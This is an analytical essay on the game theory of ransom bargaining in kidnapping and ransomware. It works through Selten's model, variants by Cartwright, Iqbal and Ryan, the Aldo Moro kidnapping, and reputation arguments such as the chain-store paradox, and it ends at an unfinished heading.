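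The family's offer depends on what it believes a to be, as Cartwright and colleagues point out. A kidnapper who would never lose his temper can also collect 500 if the family thinks a is 0.5. His demand would not give him away, because he too would get the highest offer by asking for 500. The model does not explain where the family's belief comes from.

### Danger that does not depend on the offer

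The family pays because paying makes the hostage safer, and a danger that payment can't reduce has the opposite effect. Cartwright and colleagues consider ransomware that sometimes fails to restore the files after the victim has paid, because of errors in the software. If b is the probability of such a failure, the victim is buying only a 1 − b chance of getting the files back, and the best demand falls to

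[a/(1 + a)] · W(1 − b)/(1 − q).

Suppose the hostage in the kidnapping example is ill and has a 10 percent chance of dying even if the kidnapper accepts the ransom and means to release him. The kidnapper's best demand then falls from 500 to 450. He wants the family to think he is dangerous if it pays too little and harmless if it pays enough.

Cartwright and colleagues think a criminal may find this reputation hard to build. Victims who post on internet forums are likely to say they lost their files without explaining whether they paid in full, offered half the price or ran into a fault in the program. Other victims may then conclude that paying is pointless, although the criminal only wanted to discourage haggling.

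### What better policing does

A higher chance of capture raises the ransom, because the family is willing to pay more when it is more likely to get its money back. In the example, increasing q from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the best demand from 500 to about 571. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that putting more resources into catching kidnappers is less effective than it appears.

The policy still works even though the ransom rises. The kidnapper's expected income from the ransom is (1 − q)D1, which equals aW/(1 + a), or 400, whatever q is. The higher ransom exactly offsets the greater chance of losing the money, but not the greater chance of punishment. His expected gain therefore falls from 200 to 100 when q rises to 0.3. It would have fallen to 50 if the ransom had stayed at 500. At a q of 0.4, the ransom would be about 667 and he would expect to gain nothing, so he would give up kidnapping.

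In Selten's model, better detection leads to fewer kidnappings but higher ransoms, so rising ransoms are not good evidence that the police are failing.

The family also gets no benefit from its chance of recovering the ransom. The kidnapper raises the demand to account for that chance, so at the best demand the family expects to lose 400 whatever the value of q. If the police kept any ransom they recovered, the family would treat every payment as gone for good. As Cartwright and colleagues note, q then drops out of the formula for the demand and the ransom is lower. In the example, the ransom would be 400. The family's expected loss would stay the same, but the kidnapper's expected gain would fall from 200 to 120.

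Some victims recover their money, but not all do. In 2014, an international police operation shut down the main network spreading the CryptoLocker ransomware. Investigators found the criminals' database, which had records of about 500,000 people, and many victims could use it to unlock their files, but they did not get their ransoms back. Selten assumed the reverse, that the hostage's family can recover the ransom but never the hostage.

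The punishment for kidnapping, X, has no effect on the ransom. The family doesn't care what happens to the kidnapper after a release, and when he names his price, he faces the same chance of punishment for every demand up to D1. A larger X only makes him less likely to kidnap. Only the product qX matters for that decision, so doubling X from 1,000 to 2,000 would deter him as much as doubling the chance of capture, q, from 0.2 to 0.4. If he still kidnapped, he would demand a higher ransom with the doubled chance of capture, but the same ransom as before with the doubled punishment.

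The kidnapper's losses from killing, Y and Z, do not appear in the best demand or in the condition for kidnapping, because he never kills in equilibrium and so never bears them. In this model, a heavier sentence for murder can't lower the ransom by making the family less afraid, because a is fixed regardless of what the kidnapper would lose by killing.

### Which families are worth kidnapping

The ransom rises in proportion to W. With the other numbers unchanged, a kidnapping is worthwhile for the kidnapper if W is above 600, so a victim with a low W is safe. For ransomware, Cartwright and colleagues give the example of someone who has just backed up all their files and so has a W of about zero. This person would pay nothing, and a criminal who knew about the backup would not attack.

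A family may also value the hostage highly but have little money. If it cannot raise D1, the kidnapper does best to demand the most it can raise. For example, if the family can raise 300, he expects to gain 40 by demanding 300. If he demanded 500, the family would offer all 300, leaving a 20 percent risk that he kills the hostage, and he would expect to lose 18. If the family could raise no more than 250, the kidnapping would not be worthwhile for him.

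These conditions determine which possible victims are worth kidnapping, but a potential kidnapper also has to notice the opportunity. Selten extended the model to explain how many kidnappings occur over time, using the number of profitable opportunities and the probability that someone recognises one. Kidnappings could then become more common because more people had realised that kidnapping could be profitable, even if the police were as good as ever and families were no richer. The extension doesn't rely on anything specific to kidnapping, so it could be used for other crimes committed for profit.

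## How much depends on the assumed chance of irrational execution?

Selten's kidnapper gets 500 only because α is 0.5, and the model takes that number as given. It also assumes that both sides know α and that the risk of a killing falls linearly as the offer approaches the demand. Other assumptions about α lead to very different ransoms.

### What α could stand for

Iqbal and colleagues describe the killing as a decision in which the kidnapper ignores his own interests, while Cartwright and colleagues treat it as an act of nature outside his control. Selten attributed the killing to aggression, and there is good evidence that anger makes people turn down money. Battigalli's lecture slides *Threats and Anger* (2025) list experiments on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players' anger predicted rejections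 better than their sense of unfairness did. Rejections also depended on the offers that experimenters had led players to expect.

A kidnapper's expectations may differ from his demand. Suppose he gets angry at any offer below 1,000, whatever price he names. The family then offers 250, as it does in Selten's model when he demands 1,000, and asking for 500 instead doesn't help him. It helps in Selten's model because a kidnapper who asks for 500 there is content with 500. The model's best demand is therefore best only if naming a lower price also lowers his expectations.

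*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) derives the kidnapper's anger from his expectations instead of assuming it. A player's frustration is the gap between the money he expected and the most he can still get, and the more frustrated he is, the more he will give up to hurt the other player. In the three-move game, a kidnapper who expected 500 and meets a refusal has a frustration of 500. Killing costs him 50 and the family 1,200, so he kills if he is willing to give up about 4 cents for each dollar the family loses. A kidnapper who expected a refusal feels no frustration and releases the hostage. If the kidnapper is prone enough to anger, the game has two equilibria. In one, he expects the ransom and the family pays it; in the other, he expects no ransom and gets none.

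This killing is not irrational in the usual sense, since the kidnapper does what he most wants to do at that moment. The theory also gives a different link between the offer and the risk. If he expected 500 and the family offers C, he kills when

θ(500 − C)(1,200 − C) > C + 50,

where θ measures how prone he is to anger. A higher offer reduces his frustration and makes killing more expensive for him. To kill after an offer of 250, he would need a θ about 15 times as high as after a refusal. After an offer of 450, it would have to be 160 times as high. Anger of this kind protects him against a flat refusal much better than against a small discount.

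Selten also assumes that a stays the same however much the kidnapper would lose by killing the hostage, which seems doubtful. In an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues with 294 people, the first player could grab most of a $20 sum, and the second could then accept the rest or destroy all of it. In the simplest version, which had no messages, 65 percent of second players destroyed the money when this cost them $1, but only 8 percent did when it cost them $5. If kidnappers are at all similar, a heavier sentence for murder would reduce a and therefore the ransom.

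In the versions with messages, second players who had threatened to punish a grab did so about 43 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those who had sent some other message. Making a threat may have raised their expectations and therefore their anger, but people who already meant to punish were probably also more likely to threaten. Overall, second players punished about 30 percent of grabs whether or not the experimenters allowed messages.

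Accidents fit α less well than anger does. A gun can go off by mistake whatever the family has offered, and a danger that payment doesn't reduce makes the family less willing to pay. Cartwright and colleagues report a reviewer's suggestion that a criminal could program ransomware to destroy files at random after a low offer, though they know of no case. Such a program would make the risk depend on the offer, as α does, but the criminal would have chosen it in advance, so it would be a commitment rather than an error.

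α could also describe a habit. In his 1974 paper, Selten suggested a theory of decision making with three levels, the lowest of which is routine. Someone who has always answered disrespect with violence might kill without working out what it would cost him. A habit explains better than anger why a might not respond to the penalty for murder, and other people could learn about it from his past.

Finally, α may be only a belief in the family's mind, which the kidnapper can influence by how he behaves. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, published in *Psychological Science*, describes an experiment in which people made offers after seeing a written threat and a film clip of a face. They offered more if the face was angry when the threat came with a demand for 70 percent of the money, but the expression made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which was believable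 anyway.

### When the two sides disagree about a

If the kidnapper thinks the family fears him more than it does, he demands too much. Suppose a really is 0.5 but the family believes it is 0.2. With W at 1,200 and q at 0.2, the family would pay in full only up to 250, and would offer nothing if he demanded more than 375. He demands 500, expecting to get it, but the family offers nothing and the hostage dies with probability 0.5.

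The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the family believes a is 0.8, it would pay up to 667, so the kidnapper asks for less than he could have got.

Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, point out that companies can hire professional negotiators who have dealt with the same gang before and can estimate how aggressive it is, so it is fairly reasonable to assume that both sides know *a* in attacks by established gangs. A family facing a first-time kidnapper has no such record.

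### Why counter-offers matter

If the family can make a counter-offer, the highest demand it will pay in full falls from 750 to 500. In general, the right to counter-offer divides that limit by 1 + a, which saves the family a third of the ransom when a is 0.5 and nearly half when a is close to 1.

If the family must either pay in full or refuse, it compares the full ransom with the whole risk of a refusal, but if it can hold back a single unit, it compares the saving with only the small extra risk. At a demand of 750, holding back one unit saves 0.8 on average and adds an expected loss of only 0.4 from the extra risk, so the family offers less than the demand.

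A kidnapper who wants the full demand needs the risk of execution to rise quickly as soon as the offer falls short. In Selten's rule, the risk rises by a/D for each unit held back, and a can't exceed 1 because it is also the probability of death when nothing is offered. This is why even a very violent kidnapper gets no more than half of W/(1 − q).

This is also why Cartwright and colleagues' comparison of a high a to a refusal to consider counter-offers fails in Selten's game. When a is close to 1, Selten's kidnapper accepts an offer of 90 percent of his demand about nine times out of ten, so the family has plenty of room to haggle.

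### A rule without an upper limit

Ryan and colleagues based their ransomware model on Selten's but changed the rule to

α = 1 − (C/D)^a,

where a can be any positive number. The attacker always rejects an offer of nothing and always accepts his full demand. When a is 1, the rule is the same as Selten's with a at its limit of 1. When a is 4, an offer of 90 percent of the demand already has a 34 percent chance of rejection.

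Suppose the data are worth W to the victim and the attacker's key works with probability β, so that the victim would pay at most βW for it. If the attacker accepts C, the victim is better off by βW − C on average than if he rejects it. The victim therefore chooses C to maximise

(C/D)^a (βW − C).

Raising the offer by 1 percent makes acceptance about a percent more likely (4 percent if a is 4), but it also reduces what the victim gains from a deal. The two effects balance when a(βW − C) = C, which gives

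C = [a/(1 + a)] βW.

If the demand is lower than this, the victim simply pays it. The attacker's best demand is therefore [a/(1 + a)]βW.

The fraction a/(1 + a) is the same as in Selten's formula because, in both rules, the risk starts to rise at the rate a/D as the offer drops below the demand. But a now has no upper limit. The attacker gets 80 percent of βW when a is 4 and 95 percent when it is 19. As a grows without limit, he rejects any offer below his demand and gets almost all of βW, so Cartwright and colleagues' comparison is right for this rule.

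In this model, the victim may pay little even when the attacker is certain to punish a refusal. If a is 0.01, the attacker is sure to reject an offer of nothing, but he accepts 1 percent of his demand about 95 percent of the time. His best ransom is then only about 1 percent of βW.

In Selten's model, an excessive demand makes the family offer less. Here the victim's best offer stays the same, because a higher demand reduces the chance of acceptance by the same proportion at every offer. The attacker loses only because he is more likely to reject that offer.

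Ryan and colleagues changed the rule because a kidnapper might not kill even if the family ignores his demand, whereas an attacker far removed from the consequences has no reason to spare the data. The change makes sense when the victim offers nothing, since the attacker loses no money by keeping the files locked. It is less convincing for offers near the demand. When a is 19, the attacker rejects an offer of 95 percent of his demand about 62 percent of the time. Giving up nearly the whole ransom that often is much more irrational than refusing to unlock the files for nothing.

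### When the attacker does not know what the victim would pay

If the attacker knew exactly what the data were worth, he would do best to be as aggressive as possible, since the victim would always pay and he would never have to reject an offer. Ryan and colleagues therefore let him misjudge the value. He demands the amount that would be best if his estimate were correct, and the victim, who knows the true value, responds with the best offer.

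For example, suppose the data are worth 1,000 and the key always works. The table gives the attacker's average income before costs.

| a | Correct estimate | Estimate 25% too low | Estimate 25% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 375 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 600 | 328 |
| 19 | 950 | 713 | 14 |

An attacker who underestimates the value gets a smaller ransom. If he overestimates it, the victim offers less than he demands, and if he is very aggressive, he almost always rejects the offer.

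In the full model, the attacker can also spend money on making the key more reliable and on estimating the data's value. Ryan and colleagues calculated that his profit is highest when a is about 4.68, at about 30 percent of the data's value. Halving or doubling a would still leave him about 28 percent, so the exact value of a matters little.

The case for moderate aggression also depends on the attacker demanding as much as he would if he were sure of his estimate. Suppose he spends the same amounts but asks for only 78 percent of what he thinks the victim would pay, and rejects every lower offer. By Ryan and colleagues' formulas, about 94 percent of victims would then pay, and his profit would be about 40 percent of the data's value. So uncertainty is a reason to ask for less, but not necessarily to haggle. His harder problem is convincing victims that he would reject every lower offer,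 because each rejection would cost him money.

Cartwright and colleagues add the same uncertainty to Selten's game by assuming there are two kinds of victim and the criminal can't tell which he has. Suppose three-quarters of families would lose 1,200 if the hostage died and the rest would lose 300. If a is 0.5 and q is 0.2, the first kind pays demands of up to 500 in full, while the second pays only those up to 125. The second kind offers nothing if the kidnapper demands 500.

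Every family would pay 125, but the kidnapper would then expect to lose 100 because of the risk of prison. If he demands 500, he expects to gain 200 from a family of the first kind and lose 225 with one of the second, for an average gain of about 94. So he demands 500, and one hostage in eight dies even though nobody has miscalculated. The kidnapper accepts that his price is too high for some families because his gains from the others make up for the losses. If fewer than about 53 percent of families were of the first kind, he would not kidnap anyone.

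Cartwright and colleagues write that after an offer of nothing, the files "are destroyed". But their rules make this certain only if the criminal reacts aggressively, which happens with probability a. Otherwise, he still chooses between releasing the files and destroying them. He would destroy them if helping the victim recover them were costly enough, but they don't state this condition in the result. In the kidnapping example, releasing the hostage costs the kidnapper nothing extra, so half the hostages whose families offer nothing survive.

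They also argue that bargaining is a poor way to learn what a victim would pay. If the criminal lowered his price for everyone who made a low offer, victims with valuable files would make low offers too, so he does better to search the files for clues. They think kidnappers need this less, because what governments have paid for hostages in war zones is fairly well known, but that doesn't help someone trying to guess how much a private family can raise.

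### Does the model assume what it should explain?

The kidnapper's threat is puzzling because he would not want to carry it out. Selten answers that he might carry it out anyway, with a probability that the model does not explain. One can fairly object that this assumes much of what needed explaining.

Replacing α with another assumption doesn't remove the difficulty. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses reputation instead. Its attacker gains credibility if he deletes the files of a victim who doesn't pay and loses it if he releases them, so he prefers to delete. This is like giving the kidnapper in the three-move game a benefit of more than 50 from killing, which would turn his threat into a warning. Such a benefit is more natural for a gang with many future victims than for a kidnapper with one hostage, but its size is still assumed, and the game does not include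 the future victims who would provide it.

The best defence of Selten's approach is that it measures how much irrationality the threat needs. In the main example, kidnapping is worthwhile only if a is above 0.2. But the figures depend on the rule for how the kidnapper reacts to low offers. For a ransom of 500, the probability of death after an offer of nothing must be 1/2 under Selten's rule, but only 1/3 if the kidnapper treats all offers below his demand alike. Under Ryan and colleagues' rule, that probability is always 1, and a ransom of 500 requires an exponent of 0.5.

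Under any rule, the family can offer nothing, so it will pay D in full only if the probability of death after a refusal is at least (1 − q)D/W. For a ransom of 250 this is 1/6, so a family that pays that much only because it fears a killing must think a killing at least that likely. The family need not believe the kidnapper is irrational, because it may also suspect that this kidnapper would be better off with the hostage dead.

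## When is killing the kidnapper's best choice, and what does that do to his promise of release?

A freed hostage may be able to describe the kidnapper's face, his voice and the house where he kept the hostage. Selten left this out. His kidnapper runs the same risk of capture whether he kills or not, so killing can only make things worse for him. Iqbal and colleagues replace the single probability of capture, q, with q0, the chance that the police catch him after a release, and q1, the chance that they catch him after a killing.

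They mainly had in mind police who try harder to catch a murderer, which makes q1 larger than q0. But if the hostage is the main witness, q0 may be larger, and a kidnapper who cares only about money and prison may then prefer to kill.

### The hostage as a witness

The other payoffs are as in Selten's game, including the rule that a kidnapper who kills collects no ransom. If he releases the hostage for an offer C, he expects

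(1 − q0)C − q0X.

If he kills, he expects

−(1 − q1)Y − q1Z.

When q1 is at least as large as q0, the kidnapper is always better off releasing the hostage, because the punishment for killing is at least as likely and at least as heavy. But a q0 slightly above q1 isn't enough to make him kill. If the family offers nothing, he prefers killing only when q0X is greater than (1 − q1)Y + q1Z.

Suppose X is 1,000, Y is 50, Z is 1,500 and q1 is 0.2. Killing the hostage is then worth −40 − 300 = −340 to the kidnapper. Releasing the hostage without a ransom is worth −1,000 × q0, so he kills after a refusal only if q0 is above 0.34.

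Now let q0 be 0.6. Releasing the hostage for nothing is worth −600 to the kidnapper, and releasing him for C is worth 0.4C − 600. When C is 650, release is worth −340, the same as killing the hostage. The kidnapper therefore releases the hostage only for 650 or more. If the offer is lower, he chooses to kill, so his threat is credible even if he never loses his temper.

This does not make kidnapping profitable. If there is no risk of an irrational killing, a family that makes the last offer can offer 650, which leaves him no better off than if he had killed the hostage. If a is 0.5 and W is 1,200, his best demand is 1,000 and the family pays it, but he still expects to lose 200 because the police are so likely to catch him. He would need a ransom above 1,500 to expect a profit. If he could rule out haggling, so that the family could only pay or refuse, it would pay up to 3,000 because it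 has a 60 percent chance of getting the money back.

A kidnapper who foresaw these odds would probably not take a hostage. He is more likely to face them after something goes wrong, for instance if he expected q0 to be 0.2 but the hostage then saw his face. By then he can't undo the kidnapping and must choose between two bad outcomes.

A heavier sentence for kidnapping can make the kidnapper less willing to release the hostage. If it became as heavy as the sentence for murder, so that X was 1,500, the lowest ransom for which he would release the hostage would rise from 650 to 1,400. A heavier sentence for murder has the opposite effect. With X back at 1,000, he would release the hostage for 400 if Z were 2,000, and for nothing if Z were 2,800.

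### Catching the killers or catching the kidnappers

Iqbal and colleagues work out the ransom only for the case in which the kidnapper prefers to release the hostage. They also let the family's loss from a killing depend on what happens to the killer. The family loses W1 if he stays free and a smaller amount, W2, if the police catch him. The best demand is then

D = [a/(1 + a)] · [(1 − q1)W1 + q1W2]/(1 − q0).

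They write that a higher q1 raises this demand when they derive the formula, but in their closing discussion they write that it lowers the demand. The second claim matches the formula. A higher q1 makes the family more likely to lose W2 and less likely to lose W1, so the family has slightly less to fear from a killing and will pay slightly less to prevent one. If W1 and W2 are equal, q1 has no effect on the ransom.

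For example, suppose W1 is 1,250, W2 is 1,000, q0 is 0.2 and a is 0.5. The best demand is 500 when q1 is 0.2 and about 458 when q1 is 0.6.

Iqbal and colleagues conclude that the police should spend any extra resources on raising q1 rather than q0. This looks like a weak way to prevent kidnappings. With X at 1,000, tripling q1 from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the kidnapper's expected gain only from 200 to about 167, while raising q0 from 0.2 to 0.24 would cut it to 160. The kidnapper doesn't plan to kill, so q1 affects him only through what the family will pay, whereas q0 affects his own chance of going to prison. They also note that raising q1 deters better when the gap between W1 and W2 is large enough. In this example the gap would have to be more than 3,000, which is over twice W1.

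A better reason to raise q1 is to keep hostages alive. In the witness example, the kidnapper would stop wanting to kill after a refusal if q1 rose from 0.2 to about 0.38. Getting better at tracing kidnappers through what freed hostages remember would raise q0 instead. That would deter some kidnappings but give a kidnapper who already had a hostage more reason to kill.

### When he can keep the ransom

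So far, we have assumed that the kidnapper loses the ransom if he kills the hostage. This makes sense if the family pays only when it gets the hostage back. If the family has to pay first, he can take the money and then kill the hostage.

In the witness example, killing after a payment of C is worth 0.8C − 340 to the kidnapper, because he now keeps the money whenever he escapes. Releasing the hostage is still worth 0.4C − 600. At a price of 650, which would have saved the hostage before, killing is worth 180 and releasing is worth −340. A higher price widens the gap, since a kidnapper with more money has more to lose if a witness leads the police to him.

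Because the kidnapper is safer with the hostage dead, the family believes his threat to kill but not his promise of release. It has no reason to pay, since no ransom, however large, would make him keep that promise.

Other numbers don't help. If the kidnapper keeps C either way, his gain from killing rather than releasing is

(q0 − q1)C + q0X − q1Z − (1 − q1)Y.

The threat is credible only if this is positive when C is zero. Since Z is at least as large as X, that requires q0 to be larger than q1. The first term is then positive too, and the gain from killing grows when the family pays. So in this model, any kidnapper who would choose to kill after a refusal would also choose to kill after a payment.

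Selten's kidnapper has the opposite difficulty. For him q0 and q1 are equal, so the first term is zero. In Selten's main example, where X is 1,000, Y is 25, Z is 1,150 and q is 0.2, he is 50 better off releasing the hostage, whatever the family has paid. He would keep his promise even if he could break it and still have the money, but nobody would believe his threat if there were no chance of him losing his temper.

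Keeping that promise may also cost him something. Cartwright and colleagues study this in a version of their ransomware game in which the criminal can take the ransom and not return the files. Returning them costs G, for instance because he has to help victims decrypt them. If he cheats, he saves G but faces the heavier punishment Z if the police catch him. He cheats if

G > q(Z − X)/(1 − q).

With q at 0.2 and Z only 150 more than X, a G just above 37.5 is enough to meet the condition. Victims who expect him to cheat don't pay, so he doesn't attack. Cartwright and colleagues expect ransomware to meet the condition easily, because the police rarely catch the criminals and the courts probably punish them about equally whether or not they return the files.

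They conclude that a criminal can't gain from being able to cheat. If G is high, nobody pays him, and if it is low, he prefers to return the files. This is right as long as victims know G. A victim who wrongly thinks G is low will pay and lose both the money and the files.

A criminal with many victims has another reason to return the files, since cheating one victim may stop the next from paying. According to Cartwright and colleagues, some ransomware, such as CryptoWall, became known for giving files back, while the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread the belief that paying was pointless. That hurt other criminals too. A kidnapper who plans only one kidnapping has no later victims to worry about.

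He could instead agree to take the money only in exchange for a living hostage. Iqbal and colleagues suggest adding a constant to α, so that the kidnapper sometimes kills even after an offer of the full demand. If this adds 10 percentage points to the risk at every offer in Selten's game, the highest demand that the family will pay in full rises from 500 to about 536. Because the family pays only if the hostage comes back, the added risk slightly lowers the average cost of a high offer. In the earlier example of the sick hostage, where the family could lose both the hostage and the money, a 10 percent risk lowered the ransom to 450.

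### How a hostage could promise to keep quiet

The hostage would promise not to help the police, but has reason to break that promise once free. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to let his hostage go but can't find a way to ensure his silence. Schelling's solution is for the hostage to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, so that each can expose the other. The hostage can confess to something he would hate others to find out about or, if he has done nothing like that, do something of the kind while the kidnapper watches.

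Schelling compares this with a company's right to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a company that couldn't be sued would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders couldn't hold it to its word. Likewise, the hostage needs the kidnapper to be able to hurt him if he talks, because otherwise the kidnapper can't rely on his promise to stay silent.

In the witness example, a kidnapper who has already collected 500 prefers to release the hostage only if the secret is damaging enough to lower q0 from 0.6 to about 0.29 or below. A confession made to avoid death might not do that, and other people may forgive whatever a hostage did in front of an armed kidnapper. An old secret that the kidnapper can check is therefore probably more effective than a new one.

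If the secret does work, it also removes the threat to kill. With q0 at 0.29, the kidnapper would rather release the hostage than kill him even if the family paid nothing. A hostage who could offer his secret at any time would also offer it after his family refused to pay, so a family that knew this would not need to pay. Schelling's solution suits a kidnapper who has given up on the ransom and wants to get out safely.

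Schelling also suggests building trust by splitting an exchange into small parts. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does too, they can take turns giving small amounts, so that neither risks much. A kidnapper with several hostages could release them one at a time, as each family pays.

But suppose every hostage has seen his face, and the first one freed can lead the police to him, so that his chance of capture is 0.6 whatever he does to the others. Killing another hostage after a refusal would then be worth −920 to him, and releasing the hostage −600. Unlike the first hostage's family, the other families could trust him to release their relatives after payment, but they could also expect him to release them without it.

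### What the family is paying for

A family deciding whether to pay has to compare what the kidnapper will do if they pay with what he will do if they don't. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) makes this point about threats between countries, where the value of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener will carry it out after a provocation minus the probability that he will do the same harm without one.

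If the family must pay before it knows whether the hostage will live, and we ignore the chance of recovering the money, it will pay at most W times the amount by which paying reduces the risk of death. With W at 1,200, a kidnapper who kills half the time after a refusal and never after payment can get 600. A much more dangerous kidnapper, who kills 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 60 percent of the time after payment, can get only 360.

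A kidnapper who persuades the family that he kills easily may therefore raise the risk to the hostage by the same amount whether or not they pay, in which case they will pay no more than before. Myerson warns governments that too much bluster can have this effect, because an opponent who expects to be attacked whatever he does may decide to fight at once. He also warns against confusing a conditional threat with an unpredictable one. A conditional threat works best when the other side is sure what will happen if it complies and what will happen if it doesn't.

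Myerson argues that threats need resolve to be credible and promises need restraint. He thinks weak countries usually have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, while powerful countries have more trouble convincing others of their restraint. In the witness example, the kidnapper's problem is more like a powerful country's, since the family already believes he will kill. The family may also fear that he will take the money and ask for more. Similarly, Myerson argues that a country will resist a demand if it expects that giving in will lead to another.

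The kidnapper's threat and promise are both credible only if he is better off killing the hostage after a refusal and releasing the hostage after a payment. Having other hostages can give him a reason to do both. RUSI's *Closing the Gap*, a report on kidnapping by terrorists, describes groups that abuse hostages whose governments refuse to negotiate, to put pressure on governments that do negotiate. Such a group also has a reason to release hostages whose governments pay, because the governments still negotiating will want to know whether paying gets hostages released. A kidnapper with a single hostage has no other negotiations to influence unless he plans to kidnap again.

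### The killing of Aldo Moro

Political kidnappers may want something other than money, and may see the hostage's death as useful. On 16 March 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing armed group, kidnapped the former prime minister Aldo Moro in Rome, and killed him after 55 days. Crettez and Deloche (2009), in *A cliometric analysis of the Aldo Moro kidnapping and assassination*, ask why the Red Brigades killed him, since in hindsight his death doesn't seem to have improved their position.

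Crettez and Deloche base their model mainly on Selten's, but the ransom is not money, and they also treat the kidnapping as a possible assassination of a prominent politician. They find a continuum (an unbroken range) of equilibria in which the hostage dies. In Selten's model a hostage dies only through a mistake or missing information, but in theirs the hostage can die even when each side is doing the best it can given what the other does.

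A simple example shows how a range of such equilibria can arise. Suppose killing the hostage is worth 300 more to the captors than releasing him, so they will release him only for a concession worth at least 300 to them, and the government would rather lose him than concede that much. If the government offers 0, 100 or 250, the captors kill him anyway, so it has no reason to prefer one of these offers to another. The captors can demand 400 or 4,000 and get the same result. Any such demand combined with any such offer is an equilibrium in which the hostage dies.

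The Italian government refused to bargain. Time's *I feel somewhat abandoned*, written during the kidnapping, reported that Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti rejected any attempt at extortion, although Moro had written to suggest negotiating. The Nation's *The Bloody Cul-de-Sac*, which draws on the account of Red Brigades leader Mario Moretti, describes the required concession as freeing a few prisoners, which may look small next to a life.

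However, the Red Brigades gave the government more to lose by agreeing to a deal. According to the news report *Kidnappers rule out secret deals*, they refused to negotiate in secret, saying that nothing should be hidden from the people. The government might have been able to deny a secret deal, but a public one would have shown everyone that kidnapping a politician could get prisoners released.

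The captors also had less to lose by killing than an ordinary kidnapper would. They had already killed Moro's guards when they took him, so another murder probably added little to the punishment they faced. And a political group can gain from publicity without any ransom. Cartwright and colleagues note that an earlier model of terrorist hostage-taking lets the kidnappers benefit even when nobody pays.

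Moretti's account fits less well with the idea that the Red Brigades simply preferred Moro dead. According to The Nation, he was surprised that the Communist Party backed the government so completely, which suggests that the group had expected more support for a deal. He also hinted that killing a man they had lived with was harder than killing a stranger. If so, they may have begun with a threat they hoped not to carry out, and overestimated what it would get them.

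## Can a rational kidnapper profit from seeming irrational?

Selten's model gives every kidnapper the same chance of killing against his own interest. An alternative is to assume two types of kidnapper that the family can't tell apart. An executing kidnapper always kills the hostage if the family refuses to pay. A rational one wouldn't, at least if this were his only kidnapping, because killing would leave him 50 worse off. Both types release the hostage if the family pays.

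Let p be the probability, in the family's view, that the kidnapper is the executing type. Suppose for simplicity that the family can only pay the demand D or refuse, and that the police never catch anyone. As in the three-move game, the family then pays if p is at least D/W. If W is 1,200 and D is 480, that threshold is 0.4.

If p is only 0.1, the family will still pay up to 120. A rational kidnapper can collect that money because some other kidnappers would kill. But he has to demand the same ransom they would, since a different demand would reveal that he is rational.

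### Why he can't just say so

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. The last two don't require him to change what he would gain or lose by carrying out the threat.

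Slate (2013) illustrates the problem in the lecture with a bank robbery from December 1958. A "little old lady" put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless she got what she wanted. Throwing it would have brought her no money and more trouble with the police, but the teller could not be sure that she saw it that way. Handing over the bank's money was also much less bad for the teller than being hit in the face with acid. When D is that small compared with W, a slight doubt is enough to make the teller comply.

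If the family puts the probability p that the kidnapper is mad at 0.1, he needs a much higher p to get a ransom of 480. Telling them that he is mad won't raise it, because every rational kidnapper would say the same.

An act changes p only if the two types differ in how often they do it. Suppose executing kidnappers always do something that rational ones do half the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, seeing it raises p from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.18. If rational kidnappers do it only one time in six, p rises to 0.4. Shouting and sending wild letters take little effort, so a rational kidnapper would copy them. Killing a hostage has serious drawbacks for him, but it makes sense only if there is another family to impress.

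### The chain-store paradox

Selten used the example of a chain store to study whether someone who faces many opponents in turn can frighten the later ones by punishing the earlier ones. The chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town one competitor gets a single chance to open a shop. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs in each town. The chain gets 5 if the competitor stays out. If the competitor opens a shop, the chain gets 2 by sharing the market and 0 by starting a price war. The competitor gets 1 by staying out, 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 in a price war.

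If the chain shares the market in all 20 towns, it earns 40. If it fought the first three competitors and scared off the other 17, it would earn 85. But in the last town it has nobody left to scare, so it shares, and the last competitor enters whatever has happened before. A price war in the nineteenth town can't change that, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The kidnapper with three hostages failed for the same reason, and the argument holds for any known finite number of rounds.

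Selten called this a paradox because he found the reasoning correct but still thought a sensible chain would fight early on. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the reasoning has a strange consequence. Even if the chain had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still expect it to share the market, because no amount of contrary evidence could shake that competitor's certainty in the theory.

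Rosenthal's own solution was to let players doubt that others will always pick the better move, especially when the two moves are close in value. These doubts accumulate as one reasons backwards. In one of his examples, the chance that a player departs from backward induction is 10 percent at the last move and 22 percent at the move before it, and further back it reaches 100 percent. He thought that similar doubts would keep many of the chain's competitors from entering the market.

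The paradox also disappears if the last round can end in more than one equilibrium. In an example from Myerson, two players can each gain 20 by being aggressive in the first round. In the second round, mutual friendliness is an equilibrium worth 50 to each, and mutual aggression is another, worth 20 to each. Each player can threaten to answer first-round aggression with aggression in the second. The threat is credible because mutual aggression is an equilibrium, and it deters because the offender would lose 30 in the second round to gain 20 in the first. A kidnapper can't use this method if everyone knows he is rational, because his last round then has only one equilibrium.

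### What a small doubt changes

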